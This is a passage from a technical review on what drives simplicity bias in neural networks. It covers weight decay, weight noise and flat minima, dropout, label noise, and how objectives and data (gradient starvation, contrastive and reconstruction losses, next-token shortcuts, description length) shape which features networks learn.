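In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of how decay affects the features of language models. They trained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 architectures. They compared five groups of models, and within each group only the strength of decay differed. For the smaller Llama-2 models, they tested ten strengths from 0 to 10, a range that includes the usual default of 0.1.

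To see what the models represented, the researchers trained linear probes on each layer's activity at the last token of a text. One probe classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another sorted news articles into four topics. In all five groups, models with stronger weight decay generally gave higher probe accuracy at every layer, with small exceptions. Stronger decay therefore made sentiment and topic easier to separate linearly.

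The same models also had lower-rank attention, mainly in the query-key matrix. At a weight decay of 1.0, that matrix had roughly half its usual rank in the OLMo-2 models with 1.5 billion parameters, while the other attention product was still close to full rank. At the default of 0.1, both were nearly full rank, unlike in the smaller models Kobayashi and colleagues studied. The default decay may thus do little to reduce rank in some modern models.

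Han and colleagues were mainly interested in plasticity, meaning how well a model learns from further training. They found that the best decay for this was usually higher than the best decay for predicting text:

- **Shorter training.** With 20 tokens of text per parameter, the lowest prediction error came at decay strengths between 0.5 and 1.0. A strength of 1.0 gave the best results after further training on reasoning tasks.
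- **Longer training.** With 140 tokens per parameter, prediction error was 2.609 at the default decay, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. The model trained at 0.3 still did best on reasoning tasks after further training.
- **Excessive decay.** At a strength of 10, prediction error became much worse. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the second attention product was stable up to 1.0 and then collapsed, along with performance.

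Only the decay varied within each group, so decay caused the change in probe accuracy. The evidence that better separation made the models learn more easily later is weaker, and the researchers describe that link as correlational. The probes tested sentiment and topic, which matter in a great deal of text. The two-layer calculation suggests that decay could have the opposite effect on a feature that rarely helps prediction, but the probes did not test such a feature. They also do not show whether decay reduces superposition, since a probe can read a feature that is spread over many units.

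### Low rank and human simplicity

A low-rank or low-norm solution isn't necessarily easy for a person to describe. Copying all 1,000 inputs is easy to describe, but it requires a matrix with 1,000 equally strong channels. A matrix with a single channel can add up 1,000 unrelated inputs with arbitrary weights, and no short phrase would describe what it detects, so a low rank doesn't guarantee that a person could name the features that remain.

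Networks that learn addition with remainders are a real example. According to Truong and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that one such network represented numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combined them with a trigonometric identity. This method is compact for a network, but a person would add the numbers and subtract the divisor if the total equalled or exceeded it.

The best reply to this objection is the theorem in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, which links the smallest possible norm to the length of the shortest program. If it applied to ordinary training, weight decay would favour short descriptions, even if people found them strange. But the proof assumes that weights have fixed precision. Every non-zero weight then has a minimum size, so a small norm means that few weights are non-zero. With finely adjustable weights, a network could have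 a small norm and still use all of them. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, and training may not find the smallest weights.

Rank does seem to reflect structure in the data. When Yunis trained networks on images with random labels, which the networks could only memorise, their middle layers ended with a higher rank than those of networks trained on the true labels. In at least one of these networks, the difference appeared without weight decay. Low rank can therefore be a sign that a network has learned shared structure, even when a weight penalty did not cause the low rank.

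## The view that training noise sets the bias

Another explanation of simplicity bias, besides weight penalties, is noise during training. If training keeps disturbing a network, by changing its weights at random or switching off some of its units, solutions that need exact weights will often fail. Training then moves towards solutions that still work when disturbed. On this view, a network is more likely to learn features that it can compute with imprecise weights or in several places at once.

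### What a noisy weight costs

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, worked out how many bits it takes to send a noisy weight. They imagined a sender who has the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights, then a correction for each prediction. The description length is the length of the whole message.

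Both sides agree beforehand that weights probably follow a bell curve centred on zero with width τ, called the prior. Instead of one exact value, training finds a bell curve of acceptable values for each weight, with mean μ and width σ. The weight then costs

ln(τ/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2τ²) − ½

nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. With τ = 1 and μ = 0.5, a weight that still works with noise of σ = 0.5 costs about 0.64 bits, while one that needs σ = 0.01 costs about 6.1 bits.

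Noisy weights take few bits to communicate because of what Hinton and van Camp call the "bits back" argument. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick one value from the acceptable range and transmits that value precisely, which takes many bits. Once the receiver has the correct outputs, they can rerun the training, recover the range and work out which random bits the sender used. The receiver has then gained those random bits as well, so they are subtracted from the number of bits counted for the weight. Picking from a wider range takes more random bits, so more are subtracted.

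If σ has the same fixed value for every weight, only the μ²/(2τ²) term of the penalty varies, and this term is ordinary weight decay. Weight decay therefore penalizes a weight's size but not its precision.

Noise also makes the predictions worse. Let h be the curvature of the error for one weight, meaning how fast the slope changes as the weight moves. Noise of width σ adds about ½hσ² to the error. The total loss is lowest when σ² = 1/(h + 1/τ²), and the precision required of the weight then adds ½ ln(1 + hτ²) nats. When the curvature is high, quadrupling it adds about one more bit.

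Hinton and van Camp tested the method by predicting the effectiveness of small molecules from 128 measurements of each. They had only 105 training examples for a network with 521 weights. The error was scaled so that always guessing the average would score 1. The network scored 0.286 with noisy weights, 0.317 with weight decay and 0.967 with no penalty. Noisy weights were only slightly better than weight decay, and linear regression with a penalty scored 0.291.

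The shortest description they found was of a useless network that ignored its inputs and always gave the average answer. With so few examples, ignoring every feature can save more bits than the extra corrections add. They called this result a "serious embarrassment" and avoided it by counting only 5% of the weights' description length at first and gradually increasing that percentage.

### From noise to flat minima

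The same idea can describe a whole network. Adding small random changes ε to the weights w changes the error L to

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢεᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error for weight i, and Hᵢⱼ is how much that slope changes as weight j moves. The table of all the Hᵢⱼ is the Hessian, H. Suppose the changes average zero, have variance σ² and are independent of one another. The slope terms then average to zero, and so do the products of changes to different weights. Only the diagonal of the table remains:

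E[L(w + ε)] ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) tr H

The trace, tr H, is the sum of H's diagonal entries, which is the total curvature across all the weights. A flat minimum is a solution where this curvature is low, so small changes to the weights barely affect the error. Training with weight noise therefore acts roughly like training with a penalty on sharp minima. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) gives an exact version with an extra term for how the curvature changes within the range of the noise.

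In the two-layer linear network described earlier, a channel has strength ab and an error of ½(ab − s)², where s is the strength that best fits the data. The trace is a² + b², so the noise adds a penalty of (σ²/2)(a² + b²), the same as weight decay with λ = σ². Weight noise therefore removes any channel whose strength in the data is below σ², just as weight decay removes those below λ.

Lintilhac and Shaikh connect flatness to a more familiar kind of simplicity. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, each over some subset of the bits. The function's degree D is the size of the largest subset, and its sparsity ω is the number of parities in the sum. For a broad class of these functions, they hand-designed a transformer whose trace grows no faster than ωD³. Functions that combine a few parities, each over few bits, therefore have flat solutions.

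They also trained small transformers on 8,192 examples of such functions. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with the degree, and they could not get networks to learn functions of degree above five. This fits the finding that networks struggle with sensitive functions such as parity over many bits. But the limit applies to one hand-built design, so it doesn't prove that complex functions have no flat solutions. The trained networks were about a hundred times flatter than the hand-built ones.

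### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) pointed out that flatness can change while the function stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. For a channel with a = b = 1, this rescaling gives a = 10 and b = 0.1, and raises the trace from 2 to about 100. Both settings make the same predictions on new data, so the difference in sharpness cannot affect generalisation.

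Dinh and colleagues proved that such rescaling can make the largest curvature at almost any minimum arbitrarily high. If flatness is instead defined as the volume of the surrounding region where the error stays low, every minimum is infinitely flat.

One reply is that training favors some rescaled versions over others. For a channel of fixed strength ab, the trace is lowest when a and b are equal in size, and noise pushes the weights towards that balance, so it makes sense to compare functions by their flattest versions. In support, *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that a network's sharpness jumped when the network was rescaled partway through training, then fell quickly as SGD continued. Lintilhac and Shaikh reply that sharpness and weight norm should be judged together, because a simple rescaling that lowers one often raises the other.

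The bit cost also avoids the problem, because measuring a weight in different units multiplies μ, σ and τ by the same number, which leaves Hinton and van Camp's formula unchanged. Dinh and colleagues make a similar point and attribute the problem to replacing this cost with flatness alone.

Other researchers have designed measures of sharpness that rescaling does not affect. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) builds on measures that use Fisher information, which reflects how much a network's output probabilities change as its weights change. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another such measure, but notes that a measure unaffected by rescaling may still predict generalisation poorly. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even these measures predicted generalisation poorly across modern image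 and language models, although they worked in some narrow comparisons. Such measures are a good answer to the objection about how sharpness is defined, but flatness still explains less about generalisation than its supporters hoped.

### Flat solutions that memorise

Grokking offers a more direct test, because the same network can fit its training data either by memorising or by learning the rule. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the error most, measures the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. This favours solutions where nearby weights also give low error.

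SAM alone produced the flattest networks in the experiment, yet none of its 180 runs learned the rule. Of the 200 runs that used weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% learned it, though they usually ended at sharper solutions. Adding SAM to weight decay cut the number of passes through the data by up to a factor of four, but each SAM step takes about twice as much computation.

A memorising network can be as flat as one that has learned the rule. For example, suppose the inputs are 20 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. One network has a separate unit for each of 100 training examples. Another has four units, one for each combination of the first two numbers. In both networks, exactly one unit is active for any training example, and that unit is equally sensitive to changes in its weights. With Harwani's formulas and all scales set to 1, the trace is 22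 for both networks. Weight decay still distinguishes them, because the sum of squared weights is 38,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the other.

The two networks also differ in description length. The memorising network spreads its curvature over 2,200 weights, while the general one concentrates the same total in 88. By the formula ½ ln(1 + hτ²), with τ = 1 and the error summed over all examples, encoding the weights to the required precision takes about 1,100 bits in the first network and 207 in the second. Flatness measured by the trace is thus only a rough substitute for the description length that Hinton and van Camp proposed.

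Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) had reached a different conclusion about grokking. According to *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026), they found that relative flatness consistently predicted when networks would generalise, and that pushing networks away from flat solutions caused long delays. Harwani objects that this measure can change when a network becomes more confident, even if its answers stay the same. The two experiments are partly compatible, since avoiding flat solutions could slow learning even if seeking them is not enough to make a network generalise. Harwani's result is strong evidence against the claim that flatness alone selects the general rule, at least on this task. But the modular-addition runs used all the training data at every step, so they did not test the effect of noise from random batches.

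### SGD's own noise

SGD is noisy even without added noise, because its batches are random. Its bias toward flat minima comes partly from its step size. Along a direction with curvature h, a step with step size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If ηh is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a step size of 0.1, training can't settle at a minimum whose curvature exceeds 20 in any direction.

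Random batches make the condition stricter. Chang and Khanna (2025) found in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* that SGD is more stable at solutions where many examples depend on the same directions in the weights. If all the examples share a direction, each batch corrects it by about the right amount. If only one example depends on it, most batches don't correct it, and a batch that contains the example overcorrects it. In two-layer ReLU networks, this favours shared features over units that each memorise one example, and SAM strengthens the effect.

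Chang and Khanna also found that random weight noise doesn't change which minima are stable, and only makes training leave the unstable ones faster. This is consistent with the penalty on tr H because their analysis treats the curvature as constant around each minimum. The penalty is then constant there too, so its gradient is zero. Weight noise can favour flatter solutions only where the curvature varies.

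Das and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers give some idea of how strong SGD's noise is in practice. With batches of 16 images, making the steps ten times larger cut the accuracy gap between networks with different starting weight sizes from 22.8 to 9.7 percentage points. With batches of 128, as in the earlier comparison, larger steps barely narrowed the gap. Das and colleagues measure the accumulated effect of this noise by (1/b) Σ ηₖ², where b is the batch size and ηₖ is the size of step k. Small batches and large steps can therefore remove much of the effect of the starting weights, but Das and colleagues did not measure which features the networks used.

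### Noisy labels

With squared error, SGD's own noise disappears once a network fits every example perfectly, because the gradient on every batch is then zero. Adding random noise to the labels keeps the weights moving. Each wrong label pushes the weights by an amount that depends on how sensitive the output is to them, so the pushes are larger at sharp solutions and the weights tend to drift towards flatter ones. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved that SGD with label noise converges to a stationary point of the ordinary error plus a penalty on sharpness. The penalty's strength depends on the step size, the batch size and the amount of label noise.

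Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, showed that label noise can make all of a network's units learn the same feature. They studied two-layer networks whose output is the sum of their units, with at least as many input dimensions as training examples. For certain smooth activation functions, which do not include ReLU, training with label noise and small enough steps leads to the flattest solution that fits the data. At that solution, all units respond identically to any given training example.

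The reason is easiest to see with two units that each output the cube of their input z and whose outputs must sum to 2. The curvature is proportional to the sum of z⁴, which is 2 if both units have z = 1 and about 2.5 if one unit produces the whole output. Splitting the output equally makes it less sensitive to changes in the weights, so the solution with identical units is flatter.

In other networks, label noise favours other kinds of simplicity, because the architecture determines which solutions are flat. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) used 40 examples with 100 inputs each, of which only five inputs mattered, and found that label noise helped a simple linear network reach a solution that used fewer inputs. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports that in networks built as products of several matrices, label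 noise recovered the solution with the lowest nuclear norm, a measure that favours low rank when minimised, while ordinary SGD ended with a much larger test error.

### Dropout and spare copies

Dropout adds noise to a network's activity instead of its weights. Its effect is easiest to calculate for a linear model that predicts y by multiplying each input xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adding up the results. During training, dropout removes each input with probability q and multiplies the inputs it keeps by 1/(1 − q), so that their average stays the same. Each input is then multiplied by a random number mⱼ with mean 1 and variance q/(1 − q). The average squared error is the error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction:

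E‖y − Σ mⱼwⱼxⱼ‖² = ‖y − Σ wⱼxⱼ‖² + q/(1 − q) Σ wⱼ²‖xⱼ‖²

Here ‖xⱼ‖² is the sum of the squares of input j over the training examples. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues derived the same penalty in *Dropout* (2014), using the probability of keeping an input.

Suppose two identical cues each have ‖xⱼ‖² = 1, q is 0.5, and the weights must add up to 1. The dropout penalty is 1 if the model relies on one cue, and ¼ + ¼ = ½ if it splits the weight equally. With k identical cues, the lowest penalty is 1/k. Dropout therefore favours spreading weight across identical cues. An L1 penalty does not, because the weights add up to 1 however the model divides them.

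Weight decay also favours sharing the output between identical cues, but in the earlier example the model got 80% of its output from the feature that was twice as large in the input. Dropout's penalty takes the size of each input into account, so the model would get half its output from each feature. A feature's size in the input matters less under dropout than under weight decay.

*On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold and Long, 2014) showed that in classification, by contrast, the penalty can stay bounded however large a single weight becomes. Suppose a confident model uses one cue to choose between two labels, and q is 0.5. Dropout removes the cue half the time, and the model then has to guess, with a loss of ln 2, so the average loss is about 0.35 nats per example. With two copies of the cue, dropout removes both only a quarter of the time, and the average loss falls to about 0.17.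 Redundancy still helps, but relying on one cue adds only a limited amount to the loss.

No such simple formula covers deep networks. *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (2022) describes dropout as a penalty that depends on Fisher information, which would connect it to flatness. However, *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) argues that dropout is not, in general, equivalent to adding a penalty to the original error. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber found that even for linear regression, the averaged penalty does not fully describe gradient descent with dropout. The preference for redundancy in deep networks is therefore a prediction that needs experimental support.

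### Which features deep networks keep

Srivastava and colleagues provided some early evidence by training restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network that learns patterns without labels, on handwritten digits. The 256 units learned sharp features that looked like pen strokes when trained without dropout, and coarser features when trained with it. Dropout also left very few units unused and reduced the number that were strongly active at once. Coarser features may be less sensitive to small changes in the image, but the researchers did not measure their complexity.

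There is also indirect evidence that dropout produces spare copies. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, with and without dropout, then tried to change facts the models had learned. A method that edits the weights succeeded more often in the models trained without dropout, while a method that edits the internal activity worked equally well in both. The researchers suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit may miss some of them. They did not locate the copies, so this remains a hypothesis. Spare copies would take up room that other features could use, which is one reason dropout might affect superposition.

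On flatness, Gatmiry and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), who found that deep networks trained with SAM tend to have low-rank features. But flatness can also accompany simplicity when noise isn't the cause. In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, Glowacki (2026) trained a transformer to classify sprays of particles from physics experiments, with a penalty for changing its answer when the same spray was viewed from a moving frame of reference. With the penalty, the trace was 12% of its value without it. The network's answers were also easier for a smaller network to copy, and it did better on types of particle it had not seen in training. The penalty favoured a simpler function, which also had lower curvature.

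These experiments support the idea that noise affects how widely a network spreads a feature and how many distinct features it keeps. They are much weaker evidence about whether noise would make a network choose colour over shape, because none of them gave a network two equally predictive cues of this kind and varied only the noise.

### Noise in large language models

Dropout has become less common in language models. Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012 with a rate of 0.5. According to Liu, Bauer and Manning, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a rate of 0.1, while no dropout is reported for more recent open models such as LLaMA (2023). Developers now usually train a large model on each text only once, so it has little opportunity to memorise its training data and less need for dropout.

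Liu, Bauer and Manning tested the choice to leave out dropout by training models with and without it. They used BERT and two versions of Pythia, a model that predicts the next word, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models without dropout were better at predicting text, grammar tests and question answering, and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it. These models are small by current standards, but developers of larger models had already chosen to leave dropout out. Dropout may still matter in later training that repeats the same examples, and the researchers used it when they trained BERT further on specific tasks.

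There is little public evidence that developers deliberately add weight noise when they train large language models. Random batches still add some noise, though larger batches add less. Any preference for redundant features that comes from dropout is therefore probably weak in models trained this way, and results from networks with heavy dropout or noisy labels may not apply to them.

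## The view that the objective and the data set the bias

The training objective, which may be a prediction error or, in reinforcement learning, a reward, determines together with the data what a network has to fit. Architecture, weight penalties and noise affect how it does so. On this view, a network learns whichever features improve its objective fastest, and it stops learning others once there is little error left for them to correct. It therefore favours a simple feature if learning that feature removes most of the error before the network has made progress on a more complex one.

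### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, an objective that penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Suppose the two labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and the network outputs a number f whose sign is its answer. The margin m = yf is positive when the answer is right, and grows with the network's confidence. The error on one example, and the slope of that error without its sign, are

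error = ln(1 + e^(−m))

signal = 1/(1 + e^m)

At each step, SGD changes the weight on a cue in proportion to this signal times the cue's size in the example. When the network is undecided, the margin m is 0 and the signal is 0.5. Once one cue has raised the margin to 4, the signal is about 0.018. The network then learns every other cue in that example about 28 times more slowly, even one that predicts the label perfectly.

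*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) analysed this effect, which *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had named. The earlier paper stressed the role of frequency, arguing that a network learns the features that occur in many examples and then has too little signal left to learn rare ones, however informative they are.

A small change in the data can stop a network from learning a feature. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimiser and a different architecture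 all failed to restore the curved boundary. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because of these changes, only the one to the data affected which coordinates the network used.

Changing the objective did restore the curve. The researchers replaced weight decay with a penalty of (λ/2)f² on the network's outputs, which discourages high confidence based on one cue. They also tested this penalty on handwritten digits, with the task of telling 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary cross-entropy and 68.4% with the penalty, compared with 73.0% for a network that saw only grey images.

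The penalised network still learned colour. On coloured images with no digit, both networks followed colour and scored 9.4%. But the penalised network was less confident about colour, so shape could outweigh it when both were present. The experiment is weaker evidence about simplicity. Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so any learner that minimised training error would have used it. The researchers also tuned the penalty using the test conditions.

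### What squared error changes

With squared error, ½(1 − m)², the signal is 1 − m, which reaches zero when the margin m is 1. So if two cues both predict every label, learning one can remove the signal for the other under this objective too. The two objectives differ when features affect different mixtures of examples.

Suppose there are two training examples, A and B. Each unit of feature 1 adds 0.8 to A's margin and 0.6 to B's, while each unit of feature 2 subtracts 0.6 from A's and adds 0.8 to B's. If the network uses z₁ units of the first feature and z₂ of the second, squared error pushes z₂ upwards by

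−0.6(1 − m_A) + 0.8(1 − m_B) = 0.2 − z₂

The terms in z₁ cancel, so progress on feature 1 has no effect on feature 2. With cross-entropy these terms do not cancel, and if z₂ is zero, raising z₁ from 0 to 5 reduces the push on feature 2 from 0.1 to about 0.027.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved a general version of this for two slightly coupled features in very wide networks, whose outputs are nearly linear in their weights. Under cross-entropy with weight decay, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. Under squared error, a nearly linear network can learn such independent directions separately.

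### Labels, contrasts and pixels

A classification objective favours features that predict the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested this in *What shapes feature representations?* with pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained networks to classify one property while the other two varied independently, then used linear probes to read all three from the networks' activity. Compared with probes on an untrained network, these probes generally read the labelled property more accurately and the other two less accurately, though still better than chance. They used the same kinds of network for each label, so the choice of label determined which property training strengthened.

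Contrastive learning needs no labels. It takes two altered versions of each picture, such as different crops, and trains the network to produce similar activity for both and different activity for other pictures. A feature helps if it stays the same across the alterations and distinguishes one picture from another. Once a few such features are enough for the task, learning more does little to improve the network's performance on the objective.

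Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, showed this by placing two handwritten digits on one canvas. They kept one digit at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarged the other from 20 × 20 to 80 × 80. When they trained the network with a contrastive objective, a linear probe's accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to 20.3% as the other digit grew, close to the 16.6% for an untrained network. When they trained it with labels, accuracy on the small digit stayed at 99%. In another test, they attached a few random bits to each picture, using the same bits for both versions of it. The bits made the two versions so easy to match that the network learned almost nothing useful about the picture's contents.

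The alterations largely determine which features the network learns. Random changes of colour, for example, make colour useless for matching two versions of a picture, so the network has to use other features. Robinson and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, argue that the choice of which pictures to match and which to separate critically affects which features a network learns, and that a network can minimise the contrastive objective and still ignore useful features. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that an easy but irrelevant feature can prevent a network from learning an object's class when the network has too few dimensions for both.

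Reconstruction trains a network to reproduce its input, usually by minimising the squared difference between input and output, summed over pixels. This favours features that explain much of the variation in pixel values, such as a large patch of background. For a linear network, the best solution is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.

Those directions are often poor for recognising objects. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, filtered a set of small photographs before training a classifier on them. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with only the strongest directions, which held 90% of the pixel variation, and 55% with only the weakest, which held 20%. Networks trained to reconstruct images learned the strong directions first, so they learned the features most useful for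 recognition late. On images without backgrounds, reconstruction and classification favoured much the same features.

The random bits that disabled contrastive learning barely affected a network trained to reconstruct its input, probably because they were a small part of what it had to reproduce. Reconstruction has more trouble with irrelevant variation that fills the image. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared DINO, which matches a network's activity across different versions of an image, with a method that reconstructs hidden patches. As image corruption became more severe, classification accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for reconstruction and 10.5% for DINO. The paper also proves that, for linear models, enough labelled data removes the effect of irrelevant features, but unlabelled data, however plentiful, does so only if the alterations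 used in training sufficiently resemble the irrelevant variation.

### A shortcut in next-token prediction

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct earlier tokens during training, even where it would have predicted different ones. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a puzzle in which those correct tokens provide a shortcut.

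Each puzzle is a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central node. The model is given a shuffled list of the connections, followed by the central node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write out that arm, starting from the centre. Only the first step is hard, because the model must work out which arm leads to the goal. For each later step, it can find the connection that begins at the node it has just seen and copy the node at the other end.

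Models trained on 200,000 puzzles fitted them perfectly, but on new puzzles they chose the right arm only as often as chance, for example one time in five when there were five arms. When the researchers supplied the first node of a random arm, most models followed that arm to its end almost every time, so they had learned the copying rule. Once that rule predicted the later tokens, training on those tokens no longer taught the models to trace an arm back from its goal. Models trained to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, did much better because every step was then a simple lookup.

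Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested that the same failure might affect tasks such as planning a story. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) disputes this. Small models still failed on the original puzzle when they saw new graphs throughout training, even when the graphs had only nine nodes. But hiding some earlier tokens, or replacing them at random, made the puzzle learnable with ordinary next-token prediction. Frydenlund argues that models need training signals for the intermediate steps, and that they can get these while the shortcut is still available. The fixes worked less well on larger graphs.

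*The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models solved the puzzle reliably when trained with a different objective that makes them use both earlier and later parts of the sequence. Together, these results are strong evidence that the form of the prediction task can determine whether a model learns a shortcut. However, modest changes to the same training method were enough to solve the puzzle, so the results are weak evidence that next-token prediction prevents planning in general.

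### How the amount of data changes the choice

A shortcut that predicts slightly less well than a complex feature can still win if there is little data. Marty and colleagues explain this with their formula for description length, a two-part code. On average over datasets of N examples, the learner chooses the model p with the smallest total of

L(p) + N·D(p)

L(p) is again the model's length, and D(p) is the average number of correction bits per example beyond what the best possible predictions would need. The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the amount of data.

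Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and loses 0.1 bits per example, while a complex feature takes 1,050 bits and loses none. The totals are:

| Training examples | Shortcut | Complex feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 bits | 1,050 bits |
| 10,000 | 1,050 bits | 1,050 bits |
| 100,000 | 10,050 bits | 1,050 bits |

The preference switches when the total saved on predictions equals the difference in model length, at N = 1,000/0.1 = 10,000. A more accurate shortcut, with a loss of 0.01 bits per example, would be favored until N reached 100,000.

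Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, again labelled low or high. In one version, shape predicted the label perfectly and colour predicted it 75% of the time, so encoding the labels using colour took about 0.8 bits per example. Networks used colour when they had few examples and switched to shape when they had more, which made them more robust to changes in colour.

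In another version, more data made the networks less robust. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict only 85% of them. Red meant a high label in half the images and a low label in the other half, so colour alone was useless. A watermark, which was a column of pixels at the edge of each image, showed which colour code applied, but the network had to memorise 100 random patterns to use it. Together, colour and watermark predicted every label, including the flipped ones.

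The networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then moved to the watermark as the data increased. Shape would still have worked on images with new watermarks, but using it added about 0.6 bits per example in training, and with enough examples that total exceeded the bits needed to memorise the patterns. A simplicity bias therefore protected the networks from an unreliable cue only while data were scarce.

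Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched to the watermark later when there were more watermark patterns, as the theory predicts, and switched to shape earlier when the colour cue was less reliable. The theory predicts sudden switches, but real networks changed gradually and used both features for a time.

This agreement is impressive, but it comes from small networks with two hidden layers and 32 × 32 pixel images. The networks' actual objective was cross-entropy with weak weight decay, which has no term for the number of bits in the model. The estimate of L(p) depends on how quickly a network learns each feature, so it already reflects the biases of the architecture and the optimiser. The theory therefore does not derive the choice of feature from the objective and the data alone.

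### Simple statistics first

The structure of the data also affects the order in which networks learn. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) compared training on real photographs in ten classes with training on artificial copies. The crudest copy preserved only each class's average image and how pairs of pixels vary together (their covariances). Two other copies, made with image generators, were increasingly realistic and preserved more complex patterns.

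For about the first 50 training steps, a network trained on the crudest copy classified real photographs as accurately as one trained on real photographs. Networks trained on the better copies did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The network trained on real photographs must therefore have relied at first on pixel averages and relationships between pairs of pixels, and only later on patterns that involve more pixels.

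Refinetti and colleagues explained the order for a single unit trained with squared error. They expanded its weight updates in powers of the weights. The lowest-order term depends only on the difference between the average inputs of the two classes, so the unit first learns to compare those averages. The next term adds covariances, which let the unit account for which differences are large relative to the variation within each class. Statistics involving more than two inputs appear only in higher-order terms.

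*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same order with a different objective, in networks that generate images by learning to remove noise. The order can affect which features a network keeps. Cross-entropy leaves little signal for learning anything more complex if averages and pairwise statistics already predict the labels, but otherwise the remaining error keeps training going.

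In language models, the corresponding simple statistics are the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose and colleagues (2024) generated artificial text that matched the training data only in the frequencies of single tokens or of token pairs. They measured how well Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters predicted this text at many points in training. *Position* (2026) describes the resulting error curves as U-shaped. The models first got better at predicting the text, then got worse, presumably because their predictions had come to depend on structure that it lacked.

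*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes a similar result from Chang and colleagues (2024), who trained five GPT-2 models with 117 million parameters. The models' predictions first resembled the frequencies of single tokens, and later those of longer sequences.

This order may come from the data rather than from a preference for simplicity within the network. *Position* raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in nature or in the data people collect. In text this is partly unavoidable, since a pair of words occurs at least as often as any longer sequence that contains it.

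*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) provides some support for this explanation. It studied small transformers that predict random sequences in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. A transformer trained only on sequences where each symbol depended on three earlier ones still used three when a new sequence depended on just one, because its training had never included a case where the simpler rule was right. Changing the mix of examples can also change the order in which language models learn features. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), repeating examples that lacked easy features made learning more even and reduced error on new text.

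### Cues that predict equally well

The main objection to this view comes from cases like the coloured shapes, where two cues predict every label equally well, so the objective favours neither. In another experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, two properties of each picture predicted the label perfectly. The networks consistently represented colour more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture. A linear probe on untrained networks also identified colour most accurately, then shape, then texture, which suggests that the architecture gave some cues an advantage before training.

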